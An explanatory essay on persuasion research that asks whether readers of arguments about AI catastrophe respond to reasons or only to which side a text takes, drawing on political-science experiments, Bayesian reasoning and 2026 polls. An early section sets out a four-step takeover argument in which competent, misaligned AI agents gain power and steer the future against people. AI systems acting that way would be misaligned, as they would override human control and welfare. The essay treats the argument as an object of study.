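# Do readers follow the argument or the side it takes? How people respond to arguments for and against AI catastrophe

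## The finding and the question it raises

Some AI researchers and company leaders warn that advanced AI could wipe out humanity or take control of the future away from it. Others think the danger is remote. A small body of research examines how reading the arguments affects people's views. Suppose a reader initially thinks there is a 5% chance of such a catastrophe. She reads an argument that it will happen and raises her estimate to 20%. Then she reads a rebuttal, meaning a reply that attacks a premise or step of that particular argument, and lowers her estimate to 10%. She could have reached those numbers by thinking hard about both texts, or by noticing only that the first argued for the danger and the second against it.

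Political scientists have found the same pattern in randomized experiments on political opinion, and Alexander Coppock named it in *Persuasion in Parallel* (2022). Different groups respond to the same information by moving in the same direction and by about the same amount. If Democrats rate a policy at 70 out of 100 and Republicans rate it at 40, an article in its favor might leave them at 73 and 43. They would still be 30 points apart, but both would have moved toward the article's position. Coppock concludes that backlash (also called backfire), in which people reason against information they dislike and end up further from it, is "rare to nonexistent". An older and widely held view was that this happens often.

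That is encouraging for anyone who wants to change minds, but it doesn't explain why they change. A message with poor reasons might work about as well as one with good reasons. The same question applies to AI because, in the few surveys that have shown readers arguments about AI catastrophe, estimates of the risk rose after the arguments and fell when readers also saw counterarguments.

### A sample argument and a rebuttal

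The argument below comes from AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, a list that Katja Grace and Nathan Young published in August 2024. AI Impacts is a research group that studies the long-run consequences of AI, and an existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of some comparable, permanent disaster. The list's name for the argument is "competent non-aligned agents". In slightly different words, it runs:

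1. People will build AI systems that are agents, which means that the systems pursue goals on their own.
2. People will not work out how to give these systems goals that fit with human welfare and human values.
3. Developers will make or select the systems to be very competent, and so the systems will gain the power to achieve their goals.
4. AI systems will therefore control most of the future, and will steer it in directions that are bad for people in the long run.

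AI Impacts' longer treatment, *Argument for AI x-risk from competent non-aligned agents*, describes this as one of the most common arguments on the subject and judges it "suggestive but not watertight". That makes it a fair example. It has real steps, and a reader can disagree with any of them.

Grace and Young list three counterarguments. The one that bears on step 3 is that power takes many forms, and an advantage in competence may not beat all the others in time. For example, an AI system might outthink every person alive and still have no legal authority, army or land, and the people who do have those things might be able to hold it off. This is a rebuttal because it disputes a step of the argument. A separate argument for the other side, such as that most past predictions of technological doom came to nothing, would not dispute any of the four steps.

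### Three explanations for the movement

One possible explanation for the reader's changing estimates is content tracking, which means she changes her belief because of the reasons in a message, and changes it more when the reasons are better. For example, after reading the argument she might give step 1 an 80% chance, step 2 a 50% chance if step 1 holds, and step 3 a 50% chance if both earlier steps hold. The product is 20%, which is her estimate of the chance of catastrophe if she takes no other route to it seriously. The point about other forms of power then persuades her to cut step 3 to 25%, which lowers her estimate to 10%.

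Content tracking requires that people change their views because of the reasons given. It doesn't require them to do this sum in their heads, which hardly anyone does. If the reply had been only that AI systems use a great deal of electricity, she would have had no reason to change her view of step 3, and she would have stayed at about 20%.

Direction following means changing one's belief toward the side a message takes, whatever reasons it gives. A reader who does this also lowers her estimate to 10% after the point about electricity. She may read every word and feel that she has weighed the case, yet still change her estimate as much as she would have after reading a much worse text.

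Most people presumably do some of each, in proportions that vary with the topic. To find out how much of the change in people's views depends on the reasons, an experimenter has to change the reasons while keeping the side the same. The extreme version uses a placebo argument, which is presented as an argument for a conclusion but gives no reason to believe it. An example is "AI will destroy humanity, because advanced AI is going to bring about the end of the human race." If people's views change as much after the placebo as after the four steps above, the four steps added nothing to the effect.

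People may also change their answers without changing their beliefs. Part of any change is noise. Someone asked twice for the probability of an event she has barely thought about may say 5% and then 10% for no particular reason. This noise mostly cancels out in the average of a large group. A demand effect, in which respondents guess what answer the researcher hopes for and give it, does not cancel out because it pushes everyone the same way. A person who has just read four numbered steps toward human extinction, and is then asked the same question about extinction again, can guess the hoped-for answer quite easily.

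The answer format also affects how large a change of mind appears. Someone who goes from one chance in 10,000 to one in 1,000 has raised her estimate tenfold, but on a slider marked from 0 to 100 she will probably leave the pointer where it was. On a scale with five boxes from "very unlikely" to "very likely", a slight change of mind can move someone into the next box and so look large.

People who give such answers may not firmly believe them. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported on a poll of 3,008 registered American voters from May and June 2026. In the poll, 27% said that AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, while 6% put AI among their two most important issues. Perhaps many of the 27% chose that answer without believing it. But a voter could also expect extinction, doubt that any politician will prevent it, and name the cost of living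 instead. The gap is therefore a reason to be cautious about survey answers, but it doesn't settle what people think.

### How researchers measure a change of mind

Researchers studying AI risk usually ask people how likely they think it is that advanced AI will cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of human control. People in the field call this probability p(doom), and the answers are often low. AI Impacts gives 0.4% to 5% as examples of the median answer in groups such as AI researchers and forecasting experts.

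The simplest design is the before-and-after survey. Researchers ask people for their p(doom), show them an argument and ask them again, with no comparison group. If the average rises from 5% to 8%, the argument may be the cause, or people might have given a higher number whatever they had read, because they had spent several minutes thinking about a grim subject.

Random assignment deals with that problem. The researchers randomly choose which participants read the argument and which read nothing or something unrelated. With enough participants, the two groups will be alike on average in age, party and how much they feared AI to begin with, so a clear difference between their later answers must come from the difference in what they read. The treatment effect is the difference between people's average answer after a message and what it would have been without it. Nobody can observe the same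 person both with and without the message, so researchers use the comparison group to estimate how the readers would have answered without it. If those who read the argument average 9% and the others average 6%, the estimated effect is three percentage points.

Even in a well-run randomized experiment, a demand effect can still be mistaken for persuasion, because only the people who read the argument can guess what the researchers hoped it would do. And if everyone in the treatment group reads the same text, the experiment can't show whether a worse text would have done as well.

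The standard tool for working out how far a reader ought to move is the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Evidence that is twice as probable if the claim is true has a ratio of 2, and it doubles the odds. A reader who starts at 50% should then move to about 67%, a rise of 17 points, while a reader who starts at 1% should move to just under 2%, a rise of about one point on the same evidence. So two groups that start far apart and give the evidence equal weight would not move by the same number of percentage points, even though that sounds like the natural meaning of "parallel".

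### Why the difference matters

If readers mostly respond to which side an argument takes, public opinion about AI catastrophe largely reflects which side people heard most recently or most often. The side that buys more advertising gains support, and campaigners waste their time repairing a weak premise. If readers respond to the content of an argument, the better argument has some advantage even when the other side gets more exposure, and a lasting shift in the polls is at least weak evidence of which arguments are sound.

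The problem also arises for a person reading alone. In the essay *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, on the blog Slate Star Codex, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander describes reading Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history around cosmic catastrophes, and finding his case obviously correct. The rebuttals then seemed just as obviously correct, the replies to them won Alexander back to Velikovsky, and he switched sides several more times. Then he read other cranks, who were nearly as convincing as Velikovsky but whose theories contradicted one another, so he concluded that his feeling of conviction was worthless in this field. If false arguments sound just as convincing as true ones, then sounding convincing has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the right response is to keep one's existing belief.

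Alexander's case should not be classed as direction following, because he may have attended closely to the reasons each time without knowing enough about the ancient Near East to see which were bad. A layperson can track content and still change her mind with each new text if she judges reasons by how good they look. A study can therefore show that readers respond more to better-looking reasons without showing that they end up nearer the truth.

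Alexander still trusts his own reasoning in most cases, but not when he faces notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about. He thinks that for nearly everyone else, acting on whatever argument seems convincing is almost always the wrong strategy, though he grants that only people who never fully learn this caution can discover that something basic is wrong. He, for his part, decided to trust the professors of archaeology. A reader worried about AI would find it harder to rely on experts, because the medians AI Impacts cites from different expert groups differ by a factor of more than ten. AI Impacts also includes the counterargument that most of these groups have no demonstrated skill at forecasting, and that none is known to have shown any for speculative events more than five years away.

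### American opinion in autumn 2026

Most of the experiments with arguments about AI catastrophe date from 2024 or earlier, when fewer people had a settled view. By September 2026 the worry was common. Public First polled 2,064 American adults for Politico that month, and 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and another 26% a moderate one, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most Americans also feared that AI models would act on their own to harm people, though they wanted to slow development rather than stop it. Poll results depend on how the question is worded. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked about concern that future AI systems could threaten human survival, and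 73% said they were very or somewhat concerned, but people can be somewhat concerned about something they think is unlikely.

The parties have shifted as well. In late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans had confidence in AI to act in the public interest, according to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026). In the Politico poll, 70% of Kamala Harris's voters saw at least a moderate risk to humanity, compared with 60% of Donald Trump's. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* shows that between 2023 and 2026 the share concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% to 61% among liberals but barely changed among conservatives, from 45% to 44%.

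Over those three years, the two groups did not move in parallel. This does not contradict Coppock's finding, which concerns groups that receive the same information. Outside an experiment, liberals and conservatives choose their own news and trust different politicians, and Trump was publicly playing down the danger.

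## Randomized experiments on political opinion: both parties move the same way

The view that evidence drives opponents further apart gets much of its credibility from one experiment on the death penalty. Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*, recruited college students who supported the death penalty and others who opposed it. Every student read about two studies that the experimenters had invented, one finding that the death penalty deters crime and the other finding that it doesn't.

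Students on each side thought the study that agreed with them was better designed and more convincing. By the end, supporters on average said they favored the death penalty more than before, and opponents said they favored it less. The same mixed evidence seemed to have pushed the two groups apart. Lord and colleagues concluded that social science would often "fuel rather than calm the fires of debate".

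The weak point is that the students reported their own change in opinion. A death penalty supporter who is asked whether her view has shifted may answer "I'm more in favor" mainly to show which side she is on. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) ran four further studies and again found polarization in people's reported change on capital punishment. But according to Velez and Liu (2024), in *Confronting Core Issues*, researchers who measured people's actual attitudes failed to find it. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, concluded that genuine polarization, in which a moderate becomes more extreme, happens after mixed evidence, but infrequently.

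The 1979 design also lacked a comparison group. Every student read one study on each side, so nobody could tell what they would have thought after reading two studies that agreed.

### Three larger experiments

Guess and Coppock (2018) made the missing comparison in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* They updated the dates and charts in the original study summaries and showed them to 686 people with clear views on the death penalty, recruited through Mechanical Turk, an Amazon website where people do small tasks for pay. Each person read two reports, and the researchers randomly varied whether a report found that capital punishment lowers crime, raises it or has no clear relation to it. Afterwards they asked people for their current views on 7-point scales, rather than relying on people's own accounts of how far their views had moved.

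Reading two reports that the death penalty lowers crime, rather than two that it raises crime, moved both supporters and opponents of the death penalty about one point toward believing that it reduces crime. According to the corrected figures in *Errata On Guess and Coppock (2020)*, the same switch raised support for the death penalty by 0.68 points among supporters and 0.23 among opponents. Opponents who think execution is wrong in itself might well accept that it deters some crime and still oppose it.

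One result suggests that people took in what the reports found. Those who read two inconclusive reports ended up believing in deterrence about 0.3 points less than those who read one report on each side, although the difference was statistically clear only among opponents. Readers who only counted sides would have treated both pairs as a draw, but finding no pattern is a reason to doubt deterrence. Counting sides could still explain the difference, though, because readers might have counted "no clear relation" as a point for the opponents.

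The second experiment used videos about the minimum wage and had 1,169 participants, also from Mechanical Turk. The video blogger John Green and Robert Reich, a former Labor Secretary, argued for raising it, and an economics professor and an actor argued against. Compared with people who saw one video on each side, supporters who saw two favorable videos wanted a minimum wage $1.40 higher, and opponents wanted one $0.60 higher. Two unfavorable videos lowered the figure by $1.70 among supporters and $0.70 among opponents. Some of the videos mentioned specific wages, and Guess and Coppock warn that this may have influenced the amounts people gave. But answers to a separate question about whether to raise the minimum wage, which offered no dollar amounts, moved in the same directions.

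For the third experiment, on gun control, Guess and Coppock surveyed a nationally representative sample of 2,122 Americans in June 2016, roughly ten days after a mass shooting in Orlando. Participants saw charts, supposedly from an academic article, linking gun laws to either fewer or more deaths. A combined measure of four policy opinions hardly moved in either direction. But on a direct question about stricter gun laws, the evidence against them cut support by about 7 percentage points among people who had been in favor. Theories of backlash predict that those people would hold their position more firmly. The researchers had not preregistered this analysis, so it deserves a little less weight.

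The three experiments produced 24 estimates of how supporters or opponents responded to information favoring one side, and 23 were in the direction the information supported. The exception was tiny and well within the range of chance. If the estimates were independent and equally likely to go either way, 23 out of 24 would be extraordinarily unlikely. They were not independent, because the same people answered more than one of the questions, but the pattern is still strong. Only 11 of the 24 estimates were individually distinguishable from zero.

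These results are all averages. If most opponents of the death penalty move toward a report and a few move away from it, the average still moves toward it, as Guess and Coppock acknowledge. An experiment like theirs can't prove that nobody experienced backlash, even though it can prove that backlash happened.

### The flat-tax op-ed

Coppock introduces his book with an experiment from *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion* (Coppock, Ekins and Kirby, 2018), in which people were randomly assigned to read one of several real op-eds or none. One was a *Wall Street Journal* piece by Rand Paul, a Republican senator then running for president. Paul wanted to replace the tax code with a 14.5% flat tax, mostly on grounds of fairness. He answered the objection that this would be a gift to the rich by promising to close loopholes, and the objection about deficits by promising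 to balance the budget. Coppock calls the piece "insidery, a little punchy" and says it lacks strong evidence for its claims.

Readers and non-readers then rated a flat tax for everyone earning more than $50,000, from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly favor). The researchers ran the experiment on Mechanical Turk and again on policy professionals, such as Washington staffers, journalists and lawyers. Among non-readers, the parties were more than a point apart on Mechanical Turk and about 2.5 points apart in the professional sample.

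The effects below come from the October 2021 draft of Coppock's book and cover the 860 online respondents and 518 professionals who answered both immediately and ten days later. Each number in parentheses is a standard error, a measure of how far off the estimate could be by chance. An effect smaller than about twice its standard error could easily be zero.

| Group | Effect right after reading | Effect ten days later |
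|---|---|---|
| Republicans, online | 1.13 (0.20) | 0.91 (0.22) |
| Democrats, online | 0.54 (0.15) | 0.32 (0.15) |
| Republicans, professionals | 0.52 (0.25) | 0.18 (0.25) |
| Democrats, professionals | 0.29 (0.20) | 0.13 (0.20) |

In an earlier draft from October 2019, Coppock described the online sample as about 1,000 people and said both samples moved by between half a point and a full point. That range fits the online respondents but overstates the movement among the professionals, and the effect on the Democratic professionals might be zero.

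All four groups moved toward Paul's position, including the Democrats, even though Paul is a Republican. Online, Republicans moved twice as far as Democrats. The difference of 0.59 points is more than twice its standard error of roughly 0.25, so it is probably not due to chance. Republicans also liked the flat tax more to begin with, so the op-ed widened the gap between online Democrats and Republicans even though it moved both in the same direction.

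Coppock, Ekins and Kirby argue that people read and understood the op-eds, because each piece changed opinions on its own topic and hardly any others. Among the professionals, for example, only one of 12 effects on unrelated topics was statistically significant, according to *Errata On Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018)*. This rules out some explanations, such as that reading any op-ed makes people more agreeable. But a reader who noticed only that a senator liked the flat tax could also have changed her answer on that topic alone. The researchers used the op-eds exactly as newspapers had printed them, and they accept that they therefore can't tell which feature changed people's minds.

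### How far people move, and for how long

The strong form of Coppock's claim is that a message has exactly the same effect on everyone. He concedes that this is easy to refute, since a large enough experiment will detect a difference between, for example, 3 percentage points among Democrats and 5 among Republicans, but he thinks such differences rarely matter politically. The weak form is that backlash doesn't occur. A single message that moved one group toward the message's position and another group away from it would refute this form.

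The weak form has held up much better. In his doctoral dissertation, *Positive, Small, Homogeneous, and Durable*, Coppock (2016) looked for backlash across 20 experiments and found it in no group, whether he divided people by demographics, prior attitudes or both. His book reports none either. Other researchers have reported some cases. In 2010, Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler found that corrections to false claims about weapons in Iraq could backfire. Guess and Coppock recount that when Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter ran 36 versions of the design on various issues, only one backfired.

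Whether two groups moved "by about the same amount" depends partly on how the change is measured. Between 2001 and 2019, support for same-sex marriage rose by 28 percentage points among Democrats and 16 among Republicans. But Republicans started from a lower level, so their support grew more in relative terms, by 76% compared with 65% for Democrats. Coppock uses this example to show why such changes are hard to rank.

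He estimates that an op-ed, a video advertisement or a summary of a scientific finding typically shifts opinion by about a tenth of a standard deviation, which is a measure of how widely people's answers are spread. On a yes-or-no question that divides people evenly, that is five percentage points. If 50% of non-readers support a policy, about 55% of people who read an op-ed in favor of it will.

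The op-ed experiment produced much larger effects than that. Averaged over the op-eds, the corrected figures are 0.52 standard deviations among online participants and 0.28 among the professionals. The experiment makes a vivid introduction to the book, but a real campaign would probably have smaller effects.

Effects also fade. Coppock estimates that a third to a half of the original effect remains after ten days. The flat-tax piece's effect lasted better than this online, where 80% of it remained among Republicans and 58% among Democrats. Among the professionals, less than half remained, and the remaining effect could have been zero.

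There is little evidence about effects beyond ten days. In the online op-ed study, the researchers re-surveyed 84% of participants after ten days and 69% after thirty. The difference between readers and non-readers shrank by about half in the first ten days and then held roughly steady, according to *Study shows newspaper op-eds change minds* (2018), a Yale press release. Coppock describes this as the only study in which he measured effects after thirty days. The effects of fact-checks look less durable. Coppock and his coauthors had reported that these effects remained detectable after more than two weeks, but withdrew that claim in *Errata for Conceptual Replication of Four Key Findings about Factual Corrections*. Their finding of an effect after one week stands.

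### Arguments against people's deepest convictions

Defenders of the older view could reasonably argue that people may resist changing their minds only on the issues they care about most, and that gun control may matter to the country without mattering much to the person taking the survey.

Yamil Velez and Patrick Liu designed their five experiments to address that reply. They asked each participant to name a political issue he or she cared deeply about and to take a position on it. GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, then wrote arguments about that position. Participants did hold these positions strongly. In the first experiment, they rated their certainty at 97 out of 100 on average, and in the second, 76% said they had held their view for more than four years.

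In these first two experiments, people read four one-sentence arguments that all agreed with them, all disagreed with them or were split evenly. They resisted the opposing arguments. In the first experiment, where participants wrote down their thoughts about each argument, about 9% of comments were disparaging when the arguments agreed with the participant, and 25% when they disagreed. Yet participants' attitudes either stayed the same or became slightly less certain. So the students of 1979 may have preferred the study that agreed with them, as people generally do, without the other study moving them further from its conclusion.

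The third experiment replaced the single sentences with a civil but "passionate rebuttal" a paragraph long. Participants who read it agreed with their own position about half a point less, on a 7-point scale, than those who read an unrelated text. That is a large effect for one paragraph against the political opinion someone cares about most.

Views hardened only when the arguments became abusive. In the fourth experiment, Velez and Liu told the model to attack what the participant had written. Someone who wanted free public college, for example, read that the idea was "absolutely absurd" and that it was time to "stop expecting handouts". Most people were already too near the top of the ordinary scales to register a stronger view, so the researchers asked new questions about how willing people were to defend their position, for instance in a public interview, and what they would sacrifice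 for it. The abusive text raised both measures by a little under 0.2 points.

The fifth experiment compared abusive and civil texts directly, with 1,922 participants. The abusive text again raised people's willingness to bear costs, by 0.20 points, but unlike in the fourth experiment, it did not make them more willing to defend their position. The civil text lowered people's willingness to defend their position by 0.22 points and had no clear effect on their willingness to bear costs.

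This is the best evidence against the weak form of Coppock's claim, but it does not clearly contradict it, because a person can become readier to fight for a view without coming to hold a more extreme one. The result also bears on direction following. Both texts in the fifth experiment opposed the same position, yet people reacted to them differently, so they must have been responding to something other than the side each text took, though it may only have been the insults.

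### Could participants have been trying to please?

Demand effects are an obvious concern in all these experiments. Participants could easily guess that an op-ed for a flat tax was meant to persuade them, and may have reported the opinions they thought the researchers wanted.

Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, tested whether such guesses matter. They repeated five experimental designs with more than 12,000 participants and told a random share of them what the researchers hoped to find. The information did not change the results. Even offering people money to answer as the researchers expected did not produce consistent demand effects. The payment matters because people who had already guessed the purpose would learn nothing from being told it, but the money would still give them a new reason to act on it.

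So online participants do not generally change their answers to fit a hypothesis they know about. How well this applies to persuasion is less certain. The materials in Mummolo and Peterson's online appendix include a résumé with a white-sounding name, a hypothetical country that is not a democracy and a welfare recipient who has had bad luck. The closest to persuasion is a news article emphasizing free speech concerns. None of these is much like a thousand words of open advocacy followed by a question on the same proposal.

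Demand effects may also be absent because participants aren't paying attention. *Hey participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019), a post on a statistics blog, interprets the political scientist Gaurav Sood's comments about noisy online surveys this way. Participants who skim past a hypothesis can't comply with it, but they would skim the op-ed too, so the experiment would measure less persuasion than an attentive reader would experience.

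The economists de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, deliberately changed what participants believed the researchers wanted in 11 standard experimental tasks. The resulting bounds on demand effects averaged 0.13 standard deviations. They consider this modest, and it may be compared with most effects in their field, but it is larger than Coppock's typical persuasion effect of 0.10. If their bound applied to political surveys, a demand effect could in the worst case fully explain a typical persuasion result, but not the average op-ed effects of 0.28 and 0.52.

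The follow-up surveys provide some further reassurance, because a participant who had agreed about the flat tax only to be polite would have had to remember to do so again ten days later. In a later overview, *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson conclude that good design is normally enough to deal with the problem. Demand effects are therefore probably a minor part of the large results, though they may be part of the small ones.

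Even proof that no participants were trying to please the researchers would not rule out that they followed the side a message took rather than its argument, because people who do that sincerely change their minds.

### The critics' objections

*Conversation Among Critics* (Coppock, Mutz and colleagues, 2023) is the transcript of an online discussion of Coppock's book by five political scientists in September 2023. Coppock did not speak, so the other panelists answered each objection.

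Their main complaint concerned party cues, which tell people where a party or its leaders stand. Coppock's claim is about facts and arguments, and he sets such cues aside. In his 2019 draft he explains the difference with an imaginary uncle who argues at Thanksgiving for a wall on the Mexican border. His progressive relative's support for the wall falls from 2 out of 100 to 1, because the cue outweighs the argument and she now associates the wall even more with people she dislikes. But her support for other border spending rises from 20 to 25, because some of his arguments about security persuaded her, even though her liking for him drops from 90 to 8.

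Eunji Kim objected that most political messages now come with such cues. John Sides asked how much of politics is left once they are set aside, and pointed to the many issues on which the parties have drifted apart. On abortion, for example, Coppock's draft shows that Democrats and Republicans had almost identical average opinions in the 1970s and 1980s and have moved in opposite directions since.

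Jamie Druckman answered that content can matter even when it competes with cues. He cited an experiment by Ben Tappin, Adam Berinsky and David Rand in which messages persuaded people about as well when they also learned that their own party's leader, Trump or Biden, disagreed. Andrew Little added that party cues have a limited effect because people who already know their party's position learn little from hearing it again, while new arguments can keep arriving. He also thought that the two parties' views may diverge because partisans see different information.

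More recent work strengthens the complaint. Roush and Sood (*An Unclear Gap*, 2026) showed people small declines in unemployment and inflation and named either President Obama or the Republican Congress in the question. People rated identical figures 5 to 10 points lower on a 100-point scale when the question mentioned the opposing party. That difference is at least as large as the five points Coppock expects from a typical persuasive message, although the two scales measure different things.

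Sides also observed that survey experiments force people to read things they would otherwise ignore, and that effects in everyday settings are likely to be smaller. The op-ed researchers describe an experiment in which Alan Gerber and colleagues randomly sent Virginia residents the left-leaning *Washington Post*, the right-leaning *Washington Times* or neither. Both papers increased support for the Democratic candidate for governor. If readers simply moved toward the side a text takes, the *Times* would not have had this effect. But a newspaper contains much besides its slant, so we can't conclude much from this result.

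Diana Mutz argued that if both parties always move together, they will never agree, and she questioned why the finding should encourage anyone who hopes for consensus. Druckman accepted that the original gaps would largely remain. The theoretical results in which shared evidence produces agreement are usually about facts, Little noted, and policy opinions also depend on values. The death-penalty experiment fits that distinction quite well, since supporters and opponents moved equally on deterrence but unequally on the penalty itself. Sides wondered whether a message that moves one party two or three times as far as the other should count as parallel persuasion. The online flat-tax results showed a difference close to that size.

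The panel was most skeptical about what the book implies for motivated reasoning, the theory that people process information to reach the conclusions they want. Coppock treats backlash as a key prediction of the theory and prefers a broadly Bayesian account of how people learn. Little, who builds formal models of motivated reasoning, thought that prediction was a mistake. In his models, the motive usually weakens the effect of unwelcome information and seldom reverses it, and he suggested that such motives may be one reason the parties don't converge. Druckman pointed out that Coppock did not measure or manipulate people's motives, or study how people search for information when they have a choice. But he doubted that Coppock meant to say motivated reasoning never occurs.

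That criticism seems right, because a Democrat who discounted half of what Rand Paul writes would still move toward him, only less far, and the flat-tax figures would look much the same. The panelists still broadly agreed that backlash is uncommon, and Little counted this among the book's main contributions. Mutz raised a more basic doubt about whether the specific information in a message matters much, since older studies had found longer messages more persuasive than shorter ones with the same content.

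## What movement toward both sides can show, in theory

Mutz's doubt is hard to settle by watching which way people's estimates move, because someone who weighed every reason correctly would also raise her estimate after a good argument and lower it after a good rebuttal. Probability theory makes this precise and shows what else a researcher would need to examine.

### Moving both ways without a mistake

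Bayes' rule is a theorem about how a probability should change when new evidence comes in. It is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false. A probability of 10% is the same as odds of 1 to 9. The rule is:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Suppose a reader gives AI catastrophe a 10% chance and then reads an argument with a likelihood ratio of 1.5. Roughly, this means she thinks she would be 1.5 times as likely to come across an argument this good if the catastrophe is coming as she would be if it isn't. Her odds rise from 1 to 9 to 1.5 to 9, a probability of 14.3%. She then reads a rebuttal with a ratio of 1/1.5, which returns her odds to 1 to 9 and her probability to 10%.

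She has changed her mind twice in a few minutes, each time toward the text she had just read, and she has made no mistake. But her three answers would look the same if she added about four points after any text on one side and subtracted about four after any text on the other.

The ratio for the rebuttal has to reflect that she has already read the argument. If the rebuttal completely refutes the argument, she should end up about where she would have been without either text. If it only weakens one step, she should move only partway back, perhaps to 12%. A separate argument for the other side has no such limit. With a ratio of 1/3, it would take her from 14.3% to 5.3%, well below where she began.

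The same ratio also produces quite different changes in percentage points, depending on where a reader starts:

| Estimate before | Estimate after a ratio of 1.5 | Rise in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.5% | 0.5 |
| 10% | 14.3% | 4.3 |
| 50% | 60% | 10 |
| 90% | 93.1% | 3.1 |

The person who starts at 50% moves more than three times as many percentage points as the person who starts at 90%, even though all four people's odds change by the same factor. Conversely, if three groups start at 10%, 50% and 85% and each rises by ten percentage points, their lines on a graph will be parallel, but the likelihood ratios that produce these rises are 2.25, 1.5 and about 3.4.

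Averages can hide how much weight each group gave an argument. In a hypothetical survey, half the people start at 1%, half start at 50%, and everyone multiplies their odds by 1.5. The average rises from 25.5% to 30.7%, and about 95% of that rise comes from the people who started at 50%. A researcher might report that the skeptics who started at 1% had hardly listened, even though they gave the argument the same weight as everyone else.

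### How much Bayes' rule allows

A likelihood ratio depends on what the reader already believes, including about the people who wrote the text. In the 2019 draft of his book, Coppock imagines climate skeptics who give only a 1% chance that climate change is real and then see a report that the earth is warming. They think scientists can write more or less what they like, so they put the chance of such a report at 99% if climate change is real and 98% if it isn't. (The first number is slightly higher because a worldwide scientific conspiracy would be hard to keep up.) The ratio is about 1.01, so skeptics who follow the rule exactly move toward the report, but only from 1% to 1.01%.

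The same skeptics will probably think the report is bad science. In Coppock's example, they believe that only 5% of studies are high quality. They expect a high-quality study to find that climate change is real 1% of the time, and a low-quality one to find it 95% of the time. After reading a study that finds climate change is real, they put the chance that it is high quality at about 0.05%. If the study had found that climate change is a hoax, they would have put that chance at 51%. So the 1979 students' preference for the death-penalty study that agreed with them doesn't show that they were protecting their views, because people with no such motive would also think that evidence against their beliefs is probably flawed.

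Coppock concludes that effects "of any sign and magnitude" are consistent with Bayesian reasoning, including movement in the wrong direction. In one of his examples, a conspiracy theorist sees film of a moon rocket taking off and becomes surer that the landings were faked, because a government that wanted people to believe the lie would broadcast such a film.

A theory that fits every result can't be tested, so Coppock considers adding the restriction that everyone treats evidence for a claim as at least as probable if the claim is true as if it is false. Nobody would then move away from a claim after seeing evidence for it, so clear backlash would refute the restricted theory. Coppock found no backlash, but that does not prove that people are Bayesians. He infers only that if they are, they judge evidence in broadly similar ways. He is slightly more favorable to the theory in his finished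 book. In the discussion that Coppock and colleagues published, Sides quotes the book's description of the Bayesian metaphor as "correct enough to be useful", and Druckman answers that Bayesian reasoning can accommodate a great deal.

Coppock says of his own experiments, "I know whether, but I don't know how." An experimenter can choose what people read and record their answers, but she can't directly set how likely a reader thinks the text would be if its conclusion were false. She can only change the text and hope that this judgment changes too.

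Some experiments avoid the problem. In studies from the 1960s that Coppock reviews, people saw colored balls drawn from one of two urns, one mostly blue and the other mostly red, and estimated how likely each urn was to be the source. The mix of colors determines how strongly each draw favors one urn over the other, and people consistently changed their estimates less than they should have. In a 2012 experiment with a language game, Michael Frank and Noah Goodman asked one group for its beliefs before a message, a second group how probable the message was under each possible meaning, and a third group for its beliefs after the message. The third group's answers came very close to what Bayes' rule gives when applied to the other two groups' answers.

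Nobody knows the correct ratio for a four-step argument about AI. A researcher could try the three-group design, but she would have to ask people how likely they would be to see such a good argument if AI were safe, and I doubt many of them have an answer.

Bayes' rule is easier to apply to beliefs about AI catastrophe than to views on tax policy. Little asked the other critics how anyone could apply the rule to an attitude such as support for a flat tax, which is neither true nor false. A person's p(doom) is already a probability, so the rule applies to it directly.

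### What a reader should expect before she reads

Bayes' rule allows almost any single change of belief, but it is much stricter about the changes a person can expect. Her belief now must equal the average of the beliefs she might hold after seeing the evidence, with each weighted by how likely she thinks it is. If H is a claim and E is a piece of evidence that may or may not turn up, then:

P(H) = P(H given E) × P(E) + P(H given not E) × P(not E)

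Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Conservation of Expected Evidence* is named after this rule. Its example comes from Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and in 1631 attacked the reasoning used against them. Accusers took a wicked life as evidence of guilt, but they also took a good life as evidence of guilt, on the grounds that witches pretend to be virtuous. If a good life makes guilt more probable, a wicked life has to make it less probable, so the accusers could not count both as evidence of guilt.

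A person may still be able to predict which way her confidence will move. In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines being 99% sure that Donald Trump has won an election and opening the newspaper to check. His confidence has a 99% chance of rising by one percentage point and a 1% chance of falling by 99 points, so the average change is zero.

A reader should therefore think there is at most a 1 in x chance that her probability will ever grow x-fold. If she starts at 5%, for example, she should expect at most a 25% chance of ever reaching 20%, because a larger chance would bring her average above 5% even if her probability fell to zero in every other case. If she could tell in advance that an essay would almost certainly move her to 20%, her 5% was wrong before she read it.

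Carlsmith noticed that he had made a mistake of this kind. He had published an estimate of 5% for an AI catastrophe by 2070, along with a 65% chance that sufficiently advanced AI systems would exist by then. Together, these estimates implied about 92% confidence in survival if such systems existed. He realized that he would be much more frightened than that if he encountered a machine that was better than people at science, strategy and persuasion, and he decided that 5% had been too low.

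Suppose a reader puts the chance of AI catastrophe at 10%, and an experimenter tosses a coin to decide whether she sees a text arguing for or against it. If she would move to 14% after the text for and 6% after the text against, her average is 10%, so these equal and opposite movements obey the rule. But a reader who responds only to which side a text takes would also pass this check.

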